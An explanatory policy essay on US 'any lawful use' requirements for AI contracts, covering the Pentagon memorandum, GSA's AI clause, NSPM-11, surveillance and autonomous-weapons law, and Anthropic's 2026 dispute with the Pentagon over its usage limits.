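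But this case rests on the government's power over the people it watches, and citizenship is only a rough proxy for that power. ICE mostly targets non-citizens who live in the United States. The government can detain and deport them, but a limit that protects only citizens would not cover them. Such a limit might not protect citizens well either, since an agency that searches a whole population for non-citizens has to process everyone's records.

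Amodei's broader, longer-term proposal is for democracies to set firm limits at home and then build an international taboo against the worst abuses. He suggests that large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should in some cases count as a crime against humanity. A usage restriction based on the same reasoning would protect everyone a government can arrest, whatever their nationality, and would apply to every government that buys the model.

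## The US rule that AI contracts must allow "any lawful use"

In January 2026, the Pentagon made its demand of Anthropic a general rule for its AI suppliers by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts. Such terms let the government use a system for every purpose the law allows. In March, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for civilian agencies, drafted a similar clause, but it dropped the broadest wording three months later. In June, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. Some press accounts said it punished companies for usage restrictions, but its text is less clear on this point.

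### The Pentagon's memorandum of January 2026

Hegseth's order appears in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) reports that it was one of three memoranda issued that day and that Hegseth gave a speech on the same agenda on 12 January.

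Most of the memorandum is about speed. It launches seven projects, including one on AI agents for battle management and another to give AI models to the department's three million staff. It tells officials to deploy new models within 30 days of public release and says that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Two sentences near the end deal with usage restrictions. One requires the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The other gives the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to add standard "any lawful use" language to "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured".

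Neither sentence mentions refusals. The same paragraph rules out models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers, but a model that declines to plan a strike has not given an untruthful answer. An "any lawful use" term would stop a supplier from using its contract to object to a lawful use, but the model could still refuse the request.

The memorandum is also an internal order that binds Pentagon officials, not the companies. A signed contract keeps its terms until the supplier agrees to change them or the contract ends. It is unclear whether officials had to renegotiate existing contracts within the 180 days or only start using the new language in later ones.

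If suppliers give up their limits, the law and the Pentagon's own rules still limit how the military uses AI. The memorandum makes the Pentagon's rules easier to set aside, because it creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

Outsiders can't confirm whether the Pentagon met its deadline, because no standard "any lawful use" clause appears to have become public by early December 2026. The department has released standard contract language on a related subject. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that on 20 October John Tenaglia, the official in charge of contracting policy, sent buyers templates for enforcing a 2025 executive order that requires "ideological neutrality" in language models. Harper doesn't mention lawful use when describing the templates.

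The Pentagon may have circulated a clause internally, or it may be negotiating the wording with each company. Either way, some suppliers, including Google, have agreed in substance to allow "any lawful use" of their AI.

### The clause for civilian agencies

GSA released its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March 2026, shortly after the government had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Burr & Forman, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*). The draft contained the contract wording that the Pentagon's memorandum had left to officials. The supplier would grant the government an "irrevocable" licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the supplier's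 discretionary policies. The clause would override any conflicting terms set by the supplier.

Suppose an agency had bought a model on these terms and asked it to rank a city's residents by political loyalty. If the ranking was lawful, the developer could not have invoked its usage policy or revoked the licence, and would have had to switch off any filter that blocked the request on policy grounds.

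GSA's draft said that its ban on refusals did not require suppliers to retrain their models or alter the models' weights, the one change that would reliably stop the models from refusing. Refusals trained into a model might therefore have survived, though the agency could still have suspended the model over "performance issues" and bought another.

The draft would also have made misuse harder to detect, because developers would have had difficulty investigating a suspicious series of prompts. A supplier's staff could have looked at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident, and they would have had to record each occasion in a log the government could see. There is a good reason to restrict access, since agencies hold sensitive records that a software company shouldn't read.

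Suppliers could avoid these terms only if the agency agreed, when it placed an order, to revise the paragraph that contained the licence and the ban on refusals. A developer that an agency particularly wanted could therefore have negotiated a limit, although the agency did not have to accept one.

The draft drew objections from advocates of AI regulation and from business. In its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation expressed "grave concerns" and singled out the draft's irrevocable licence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in its *Response to Proposed GSAR Clause* (2026) that the draft could limit competition and raise the government's costs.

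GSA published a much narrower version in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new version replaced the lawful-purpose licence with one limited to the purposes and scope of work in each contract. It also restricted the government to the model's commercially available features.

This improved a developer's position. Under the March draft, an agency with a contract could have put the model to any new lawful use. Under the June draft, an agency that wanted a loyalty ranking would have to describe that kind of work in the contract, and the developer could decline to sign. A vague description, such as "data analysis", might still cover the ranking. The PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence.

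The June draft drew more than 75 comments, and the main complaints were now about other issues. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule entirely. Palantir argued that GSA had no authority to make a government-wide rule, and that a company offering other developers' models could not answer for how those models behave. Nvidia objected that the developer of an open-weight model may have no relationship with the government or access to its data, and so could not meet the clause's obligations.

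GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", a departure from its purchasing regulations that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it immediately, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes from the June draft in detail, and none of them restores the lawful-purpose licence or the ban on refusals. Formal rulemaking is still to come, so GSA could revise the wording again.

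The final clause takes precedence over a supplier's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). That provision threatens usage restrictions less than it did in March, when the clause also gave the government a right to every lawful use, which would have conflicted with almost any restriction. The government can now suspend a model at any time. Suppliers must report material changes that weaken a model's safety guardrails or degrade its performance within seven days. A developer that trained its model to refuse more of an agency's work would probably have to report that too.

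The clause still puts some pressure on suppliers. It requires "reasonable efforts" to make models prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and it lets the government test them for "unsolicited ideological content". *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the final version a significant improvement but thought an official could still use the "reasonable efforts" provision to "force the hand of a vendor". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. An agency could perhaps apply the phrase to a model that explains its refusals in moral terms.

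By then, civilian and military buyers were treating Anthropic very differently. In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off the company's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On 27 October GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic and offered agencies a 40% discount on Claude (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

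### NSPM-11

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It covers the Pentagon, the intelligence services and other agencies with a national security role, and it replaces the Biden White House's October 2024 memorandum. Three provisions of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) concern usage restrictions.

Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary has the capability to block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system on which personnel depend for their missions "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The condition about knowledge and approval could apply to the whole list, which would let a company keep an off switch that needs the government's consent, or only to modifications, in which case the company may not have an off switch at all.

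Section 2(d) bars national security agencies from developing or using American AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance. The surveillance ban is narrower than the limit Anthropic wanted, because it permits surveillance on any scale if it is lawful and officials have authorised it.

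Under section 3(b), the secretary of war, the director of national intelligence and other agency heads must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that "have repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with section 2. They may terminate for default, which treats the supplier as having failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The order also covers companies that work only as subcontractors, as Anthropic did when it supplied its models to the Pentagon.

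Agency heads can grant waivers of up to one year when they need a company for national security purposes, such as urgent operations, testing or sharing threat intelligence. The agency head must personally report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not specify whether an agency can renew an expired waiver. Such waivers would be useful to agencies like the National Security Agency, which continued to use an Anthropic model after the company was blacklisted.

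### Which restrictions NSPM-11 covers

PureSource News reported that NSPM-11 orders agencies to end contracts with companies "that restrict the government's use of their AI technology". Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) is closer to the text and describes a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy. This is still slightly too broad, because the penalty depends on section 2, not on administration policy in general. Neither "usage policy" nor "any lawful use" appears in NSPM-11, although Hegseth had used both phrases five months earlier.

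The clearest case is a developer suspending an agency's account. This prevents the agency from using the system, and section 2(c) makes no exception for suspensions made because the agency broke the contract. One suspension might not amount to a repeated pattern, but section 2(c) directs agencies to remove the ability to suspend accounts before anyone uses it.

Model updates are nearly as clear. A developer that made a model refuse more requests without telling the government would have materially modified it. A stricter filter in the safety stack would probably count too. There is no conflict if the developer discloses the change and the government approves it. Withholding the next model is different, since the agency's existing model still works as before. However, Section 2(a) calls for the most advanced models "without delay", so an official could still object.

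Refusals that were already in the model when the government accepted it are harder to classify. The developer has not modified anything, and the government could test the model first. But section 2(c) also requires systems to be reliable and steerable, and NSPM-11 defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure". A model that refuses a lawful order arguably does not meet this definition. That would be a better reason to buy a different model than to punish the developer, unless the developer kept supplying models with the same refusals after the government had complained.

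The press accounts are weakest on contract terms. An agency's written promise not to use a model for mass surveillance does not by itself prevent that use. If the contract never allowed the use, the promise also does not take away a system that personnel already depend on. Critics could respond that a developer does have a capability to "prevent use", because it can sue over a breach or end the contract. An agency could counter this by insisting on a clause that rules out any interruption of service. The limit would remain in the contract, but the developer would lose its most effective means of enforcing it.

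On this reading, Anthropic's arrangement with the Pentagon complied with section 2(c) better than OpenAI's cloud arrangement does, because it gave Anthropic no way to stop a deployed model. Open-weight models would comply best. NSPM-11 therefore favours the forms of supply in which usage restrictions are hardest to enforce.

Officials may not read the text this carefully. The memorandum does not define a "pattern of conduct" and gives companies no procedure for disputing such a finding, though they may have remedies under ordinary contract law. Section 2(a) also directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which an official could take to include usage policies. A company that repeatedly refused to sign "any lawful use" terms would take a real risk, even though section 2 does not clearly forbid refusal.

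### What agencies have done, and how others judged it

NSPM-11 set a deadline of 3 September 2026 for several policies, including a revised Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, rules governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex. Agencies had until 3 October to update their purchasing procedures so they could quickly adopt advanced models from several suppliers.

Outsiders can't easily tell how far the penalty in section 3(b) has been applied, because the reports on waivers go to the White House and the classified annex may contain further instructions. The Pentagon's move away from Anthropic is weak evidence that the penalty has been applied, since the government had blacklisted the company months before NSPM-11 existed.

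Supporters mostly praised the memorandum for modernising the government's use of AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) emphasised faster adoption, controllable systems and clear accountability. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had attacked GSA's irrevocable licence in April, also welcomed NSPM-11. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* highlighted the group's approval of updated policies on military AI and the recruitment of technical staff. The group's April criticism is compatible with this approval, since a government can hire engineers and buy from more suppliers without demanding a right to every lawful use.

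*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, gave a more mixed assessment and set out what Congress should do next. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, was harsher. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The text gives this criticism some support. Section 2(d) mostly repeats agencies' existing duties, and under section 7(c), NSPM-11 creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Presidents routinely include such a disclaimer, so it is not a sign of bad faith. But it means that a person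 under surveillance would have to rely on some other law, and a developer that had accepted "any lawful use" could object only if that law forbade the agency's conduct.

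## What a test of lawfulness permits and forbids

A contract that allows "any lawful use" of a capable model restricts an agency only as far as US law does. Some prohibitions are strong. Officials who wiretapped a million Americans without court orders would be committing crimes. But the law regulates how agencies obtain information more closely than how they use it, and no statute bans autonomous weapons. The executive branch also wrote several of the rules and can rewrite them.

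### Who can change the rules

| Kind of rule | Examples | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Fourth Amendment | Congress and the states by amendment, or the Supreme Court by reinterpretation |
| Statute | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Posse Comitatus Act, Privacy Act | Congress, normally with the president's signature |
| Executive order | Executive Order 12333 | The president alone |
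| Departmental policy | Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's intelligence manual | The defence secretary, who needs the attorney general's approval for the intelligence manual |

An executive order gives little protection against the sitting president. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed a Justice Department opinion that a president who departs from an executive order has modified or waived it rather than violated it, and need not publish the change.

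Officers have to follow departmental policy such as Directive 3000.09, but a use that breaks only the directive might still count as "lawful" under a contract that doesn't mention departmental policy.

### The law on surveillance

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to conduct a search. For decades, the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for records they share with a company, such as the phone numbers they dial. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court made an exception for location records. The government had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone locations with court orders that required less evidence than a warrant, and the Court ruled that this was a search. *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (Root, 2026) quotes the Court's refusal to give the state "unrestricted access" to a phone company's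 location database.

The Court extended this protection in June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a $195,000 robbery at a Virginia credit union had used a geofence warrant, which makes a company hand over data on all the phones in an area. The Court decided that people can reasonably expect privacy in records of their phones' locations, so police conduct a search when they get those records from a third party, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) points out that this was a search even though the police had asked for only two hours of data. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* explains that the Court left lower courts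 to decide whether the warrant was valid. It is therefore still unclear when one warrant can cover many people who are not suspected of a crime.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs spying inside the United States for intelligence purposes. To wiretap an American there, an agency normally must persuade a judge on a special court that the person is probably working for a foreign power. Under section 702, which covers foreigners abroad, the court approves only general procedures. Agencies may not target a foreigner as a pretext for spying on an American, but they may keep many of the messages Americans exchange with real targets.

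Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, covers much of the intelligence collection that FISA does not, especially abroad. *All Lawful Use*, a guest essay on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers who consulted an expert in national security law, gives the example of an agency that taps an undersea cable to look for al-Qaeda and also picks up the data of millions of Americans. The essay argues that the agency may keep that data but may search it only in a targeted way. The order requires each agency to follow procedures approved by the attorney general when it handles information about Americans, but no court has to approve the collection.

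The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 forbids using federal troops to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The Insurrection Act is the best-known exception. The 1878 act does not restrict the FBI or ICE, and it places few limits on data analysis. Courts have mainly asked whether soldiers took a direct part in police work, such as searches and arrests, and another statute lets the military give the police information collected during its normal operations.

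### Personal files on a million residents

Commercially available information is personal data that anyone, including a government agency, can buy from data brokers. Suppose an intelligence agency within the Pentagon buys a year of location and browsing records on a million residents of one city and uses a model to link the records into a file on each person.

The purchase itself is probably legal, though the Fourth Amendment now makes this less certain. FISA regulates wiretaps and court-ordered disclosure, and buying data is neither. The Stored Communications Act limits when phone and internet companies can give customers' records to the government, but it generally doesn't cover brokers that get their data from weather apps or games. Executive Order 12333 lets intelligence agencies collect publicly available information, which under the Pentagon's intelligence manual includes anything the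 public can buy. A purchase this large might need approval from the agency's head, who would have to consider how much of the data concerned Americans and how sensitive it was, but could still approve it.

The constitutional question is whether *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* cover purchases. The government used legal orders to get the records in both cases, so the Court did not have to decide. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data it bought. It also said it had let staff search its American location data only five times in two and a half years. *Chatrie* makes the agency's position harder to defend, because the Court based its ruling on people's expectation of privacy in the records, and a purchase reveals the same movements as a court order. The agency could answer that nobody can expect privacy in data that any advertiser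 can buy. In a letter released in January 2024, the National Security Agency (NSA) confirmed that it bought some records of Americans' internet use. Those records have weaker protection, since both decisions were about location.

Next, the agency has the model attach names. Brokers usually sell location records under an advertising identifier, so the model finds where each phone is kept overnight and looks up who lives there. It then matches the browsing records to the phones using details such as internet addresses. No federal statute specifically forbids an agency to do this. But once the agency can look up a file by name, the Privacy Act of 1974 applies. The agency must publish a notice that the files exist, but it can exempt classified files from the rule that lets people see their own files.

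The Fourth Amendment argument is stronger for the linked file than for each separate dataset, because *Carpenter* depended heavily on how much a long record of someone's movements reveals, and the linked file reveals more. But courts have usually asked how the government got its information, not how thoroughly the government studied it afterwards. A resident who objected only to the linking would probably need a new ruling.

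The agency then asks the model to infer each resident's religion, politics and health from their visits to churches, protests and clinics. The Privacy Act bars agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, which include worship, speech and peaceful assembly, with exceptions for records that a statute expressly authorises and records within an authorised law enforcement activity. The Pentagon's manual also forbids collecting information about Americans solely to monitor activities the First Amendment protects, so an official who can name a second purpose, such as protecting a military base, may be able to avoid that ban. The health inferences have less protection, because the federal medical privacy rules bind hospitals and insurers but not someone who works out from a phone's location that its owner visited a cancer clinic.

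With the files complete, the agency asks for the fifty residents most likely to organise a protest. This request is hard to reconcile with the Privacy Act, but no statute requires the agency to get a warrant before searching data it has bought. The rules were stricter for messages collected under section 702. After Congress tightened those rules in 2024, an FBI employee generally needed approval from a supervisor or lawyer to search the messages for information about an American. An agency can therefore face more legal obstacles when it looks up one person in its intercepted messages than when it ranks all of a city's residents using bought data.

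The law is strictest when officials act on the list. Police may not arrest people for planning a lawful protest, the government may not dismiss most public employees for their politics, and soldiers may not make the arrests unless an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act applies. But the residents can challenge the list only if they learn it exists. Even then, anyone suing for damages under the Privacy Act must prove a financial loss, because the Supreme Court ruled in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) that distress alone is not enough.

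### Directive 3000.09 and autonomous weapons

The law requires commanders to take feasible steps to spare civilians whatever technology they use, ABC17 News explains. But no statute specifically forbids autonomous weapons, and neither does Pentagon policy, although the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that many news reports have claimed it does.

The policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023) requires both kinds to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

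The directive does not define "appropriate". In 2018 the US government called it a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon and the type of warfare. Human judgement can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service, and does not require manual control. A commander who sent drones into an area and let them choose their own targets could therefore comply, provided that testing and training were adequate and the law of war was respected.

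A defence official described the policy differently in June 2026, telling NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive, a human operator had always been "in the loop" when the military used autonomous capabilities. That may describe the Pentagon's practice, but the directive's text does not require it. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

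Pentagon policy requires the military to test autonomous weapons under realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask an operator for more input. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks are exempt from this review if an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for any weapon in cases of "urgent military need".

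Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt too, so the Pentagon's own classification can determine whether a weapon gets a senior review. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a difficult case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they still count as attacking a group that a person selected.

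The directive also excludes cyber operations, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, which leaves out much of what language models do in war. If an officer asks a model to propose targets from intelligence reports and then approves the strikes, no autonomous weapon is involved. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should explicitly cover software that selects targets and directs drones, because such software will soon make the lethal decision. That definition would be more useful to AI developers, whose models are more likely to direct drones than to run on board. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that, as of early 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model within autonomous weapons.

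The directive is meant to prevent failures that lead to unintended attacks, such as a drone hitting the wrong convoy. A larger gap is that it offers little protection when a leader deliberately orders an attack on his own population. Other laws forbid that order, but enforcing them has depended on soldiers refusing to carry it out, and a robotic force might always obey. Passing the directive's tests might even increase the danger, since a more reliable weapon would be less likely to fail when given an unlawful order.

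### The revision due in September 2026

No updated version of the directive appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline in NSPM-11. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or issued a revision without publishing it. By law the secretary must tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. If the revision was issued on time, the committees should have heard about it by early October, but they were not required to tell anyone else.

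In a June letter, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks to US troops and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire (Gallego 2026). NOTUS reported about a week later that he had received no reply. Republican senator Mike Rounds offered a reason for change, telling NOTUS that any AI policy could be out of date within six months. NSPM-11 requires an annual review of the directive. This is a sensible response to that problem, but it also gives the Pentagon a regular opportunity to loosen the rules.

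The Pentagon has meanwhile pressed ahead with autonomous weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the military's adoption of drones and robots (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is due to begin operating by October 2027. Its planners want legislation, but they wrote in a November memo that if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

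### The case against relying on the law

The executive branch is the first to decide what the law means, and it often decides in secret. After the September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, including the numbers, times and durations but not the conversations. Government lawyers at first justified the program by citing the president's constitutional powers. Astral Codex Ten recounts that many Justice Department officials threatened to resign over the surveillance, some of them without knowing what it involved.

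In 2006 the government moved the phone-records programme under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed it to obtain business records "relevant" to an authorised investigation. It argued that the whole collection was relevant because some of the records would prove useful. FISA court judges repeatedly approved this reading, but the court wrote no opinion explaining it until 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked the programme to the press. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorised the programme.

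An AI developer that had supplied the phone-records programme under an "any lawful use" contract would have found it very hard to object between 2006 and 2015. The Justice Department and a federal court had called the collection lawful, and secrecy rules would probably have kept the developer from learning what its model was doing. Secrecy also keeps victims out of court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. The American Civil Liberties Union could challenge the phone-records programme four months later only because Snowden had leaked an order that covered its phone company.

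Outsiders know little about how the Pentagon applies its weapons policy. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined that year to say which weapons had gone through the senior review. Small Wars Journal reports that NSPM-11 promises "rigorous oversight" of military AI without specifying who will carry it out.

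Another objection is that lawmakers and judges wrote many of the rules when surveillance needed much human labour. Justice Samuel Alito made the point in *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about a GPS tracker that police had put on a suspect's car. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Police could legally follow almost anyone in public, but lacked the resources to follow everyone. Reading a population's messages now takes little human labour because models can do it, and the same is true of the personal files in the example above. A law that lets an agency buy data was much less dangerous when the agency had too few analysts to study the data. Astral Codex Ten describes this as the most compelling reason to worry about lawful surveillance.

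The government can also change many of the rules that restrain it. The Pentagon can revise Directive 3000.09, and the president can rewrite Executive Order 12333. Congress requires the Pentagon to report on changes to the directive, on waivers, and on the approval and deployment of autonomous weapons. These reports help members of Congress object, but Congress can stop a change only by passing a law, which the president can veto. A statute is harder to loosen, but a president whose party controls Congress may be able to do it.

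### What oversight can correct

Defenders of the legal test reply that the American system corrects abuses. A month after *ACLU v. Clapper*, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection of phone records. The Supreme Court decided both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* against the government, so courts have adapted the Fourth Amendment to new technology, if slowly. Congress passed FISA in response to abuses that Senate investigators exposed in the 1970s, including the FBI's spying on Martin Luther King Jr. and the NSA's reading of Americans' telegrams.

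Section 702 shows the strengths and weaknesses of this oversight. A court opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of its databases, including searches for people arrested at protests and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department auditors found many of the violations, the court criticised them, and the FBI tightened its rules. Its searches for Americans fell from about three million in 2021 to fewer than 60,000 in 2023, although one hacking investigation accounted for more than half of the 2021 total. Most of this improvement came from within government, and it depended on auditors and judges who could inspect the searches and were willing to report what they found.

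That independence is not guaranteed. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them.

The other part of the reply is that private rules have no better claim to authority. Voters can replace a Congress that passes bad surveillance laws, but not the board of an AI company. OpenAI deleted its ban on military uses without an announcement, while a federal agency usually has to publish a proposal and take comments before changing a formal regulation. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the revision of Directive 3000.09, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress should be the one to guarantee a human role in decisions to use force.

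This is a strong argument about who should have the final say, but it is less convincing as evidence that current law is sufficient. The bulk collection of phone records lasted about fourteen years, and the public could not contest it until it was leaked. A delay that long is bad even when the government only stores records. If officials were using AI to entrench themselves in power, the courts and elections that eventually corrected the phone-records programme might no longer be able to correct the abuse. Astral Codex Ten suggests that developers may at first need safeguards broader than the law, because lawmakers have not yet written rules for powerful autonomous systems. On that view, a company would have much less reason to keep its own limits once Congress passed an adequate statute.

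## Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose. It thought the law allowed too much surveillance, and it did not trust its models to run weapons on their own. The government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. By October the Pentagon had replaced Claude with rival models in most or all of its work. In November Anthropic held the largest initial public offering on record.

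### From a software deal to an ultimatum

The dispute grew out of a routine negotiation in the autumn of 2025 over how to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit, the Pentagon asked the company to drop its usage policy on the platform, then extended the demand to every present and future deployment of Claude. Anthropic agreed, except that it kept its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

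The Pentagon had used Claude Gov under both limits since March 2025. With those limits in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it the two-year agreement of July 2025. It offered no evidence that anyone there had called Claude insecure before the dispute, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). But a customer can later object to a term it once accepted, especially once it relies on the product. By early 2026, Claude was reportedly the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model and the only one on its classified systems.

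One dispute was over who would grant exceptions to Anthropic's limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon. He told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. Michael described this as an "approval role" in military operations. Anthropic replied that it had never wanted such a role and had proposed contract language disclaiming it. Both accounts may be accurate. A company may see its willingness to waive a ban in an emergency as flexibility, even though a commander would still need its permission.

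The next dispute arose after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in January 2026. Axios reported in February that the forces had used Claude in the operation. In a memo justifying the blacklisting, Michael wrote that Anthropic's leadership had "questioned" a use of its technology during active operations, although the contract clearly permitted that use. He later explained that he was referring to a comment an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a company that supplied the Pentagon with operational software. The district court noted that he identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use.

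Amodei said that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations". An executive could have asked about the raid without objecting to it, so the two accounts do not directly contradict each other. Neither side has published the conversation, so its tone cannot be checked. Pentagon officials evidently took the question as a sign that Anthropic might object to a later operation, and Fox News reported that the question had prompted them to review the company as a possible supply chain risk.

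By mid-February, officials were threatening Anthropic through the press. One told Axios that removing Claude would be a lot of trouble and that the Pentagon would make the company "pay a price" for it. On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses". A senior official set a deadline of 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February.

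### What the two limits covered

Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he named the two uses as "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons". By the second he meant weapons that choose and attack their targets automatically and so "take humans out of the loop entirely". He didn't define mass surveillance, but gave the example of using AI to assemble purchased records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life.

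Much military and intelligence work falls outside these descriptions:

| Use of Claude | Position under the two limits |
|---|---|
| A weapon selects and attacks targets with no person involved | Forbidden for now |
| A partly autonomous weapon, like those used in Ukraine | Allowed |
| Claude proposes targets and an officer approves the strikes | Allowed |
| Research to make autonomous weapons more reliable | Allowed, and Anthropic offered to help |
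| An agency builds files on a million Americans from purchased data | Forbidden |
| Lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence | Allowed |
| Lawful investigation of one American suspect | Allowed, since it is not mass surveillance |

The boundaries are imprecise. Amodei did not specify how many people an agency could watch before the surveillance became "mass". He wrote of "domestic" surveillance, but Anthropic also described the limit as covering surveillance "of Americans", which may exclude immigrants living in the country.

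His reasons for the two limits also differed. On weapons, he argued that current models are too unreliable and that proper safeguards do not yet exist. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" for national defence, so this limit would presumably lapse once the technology improved. On surveillance, he argued that the practice is incompatible with democratic values and is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI, an objection that a more accurate model would not resolve. In court, Anthropic added the practical argument that Claude might gather far more information than its users intended and so break privacy laws by accident.

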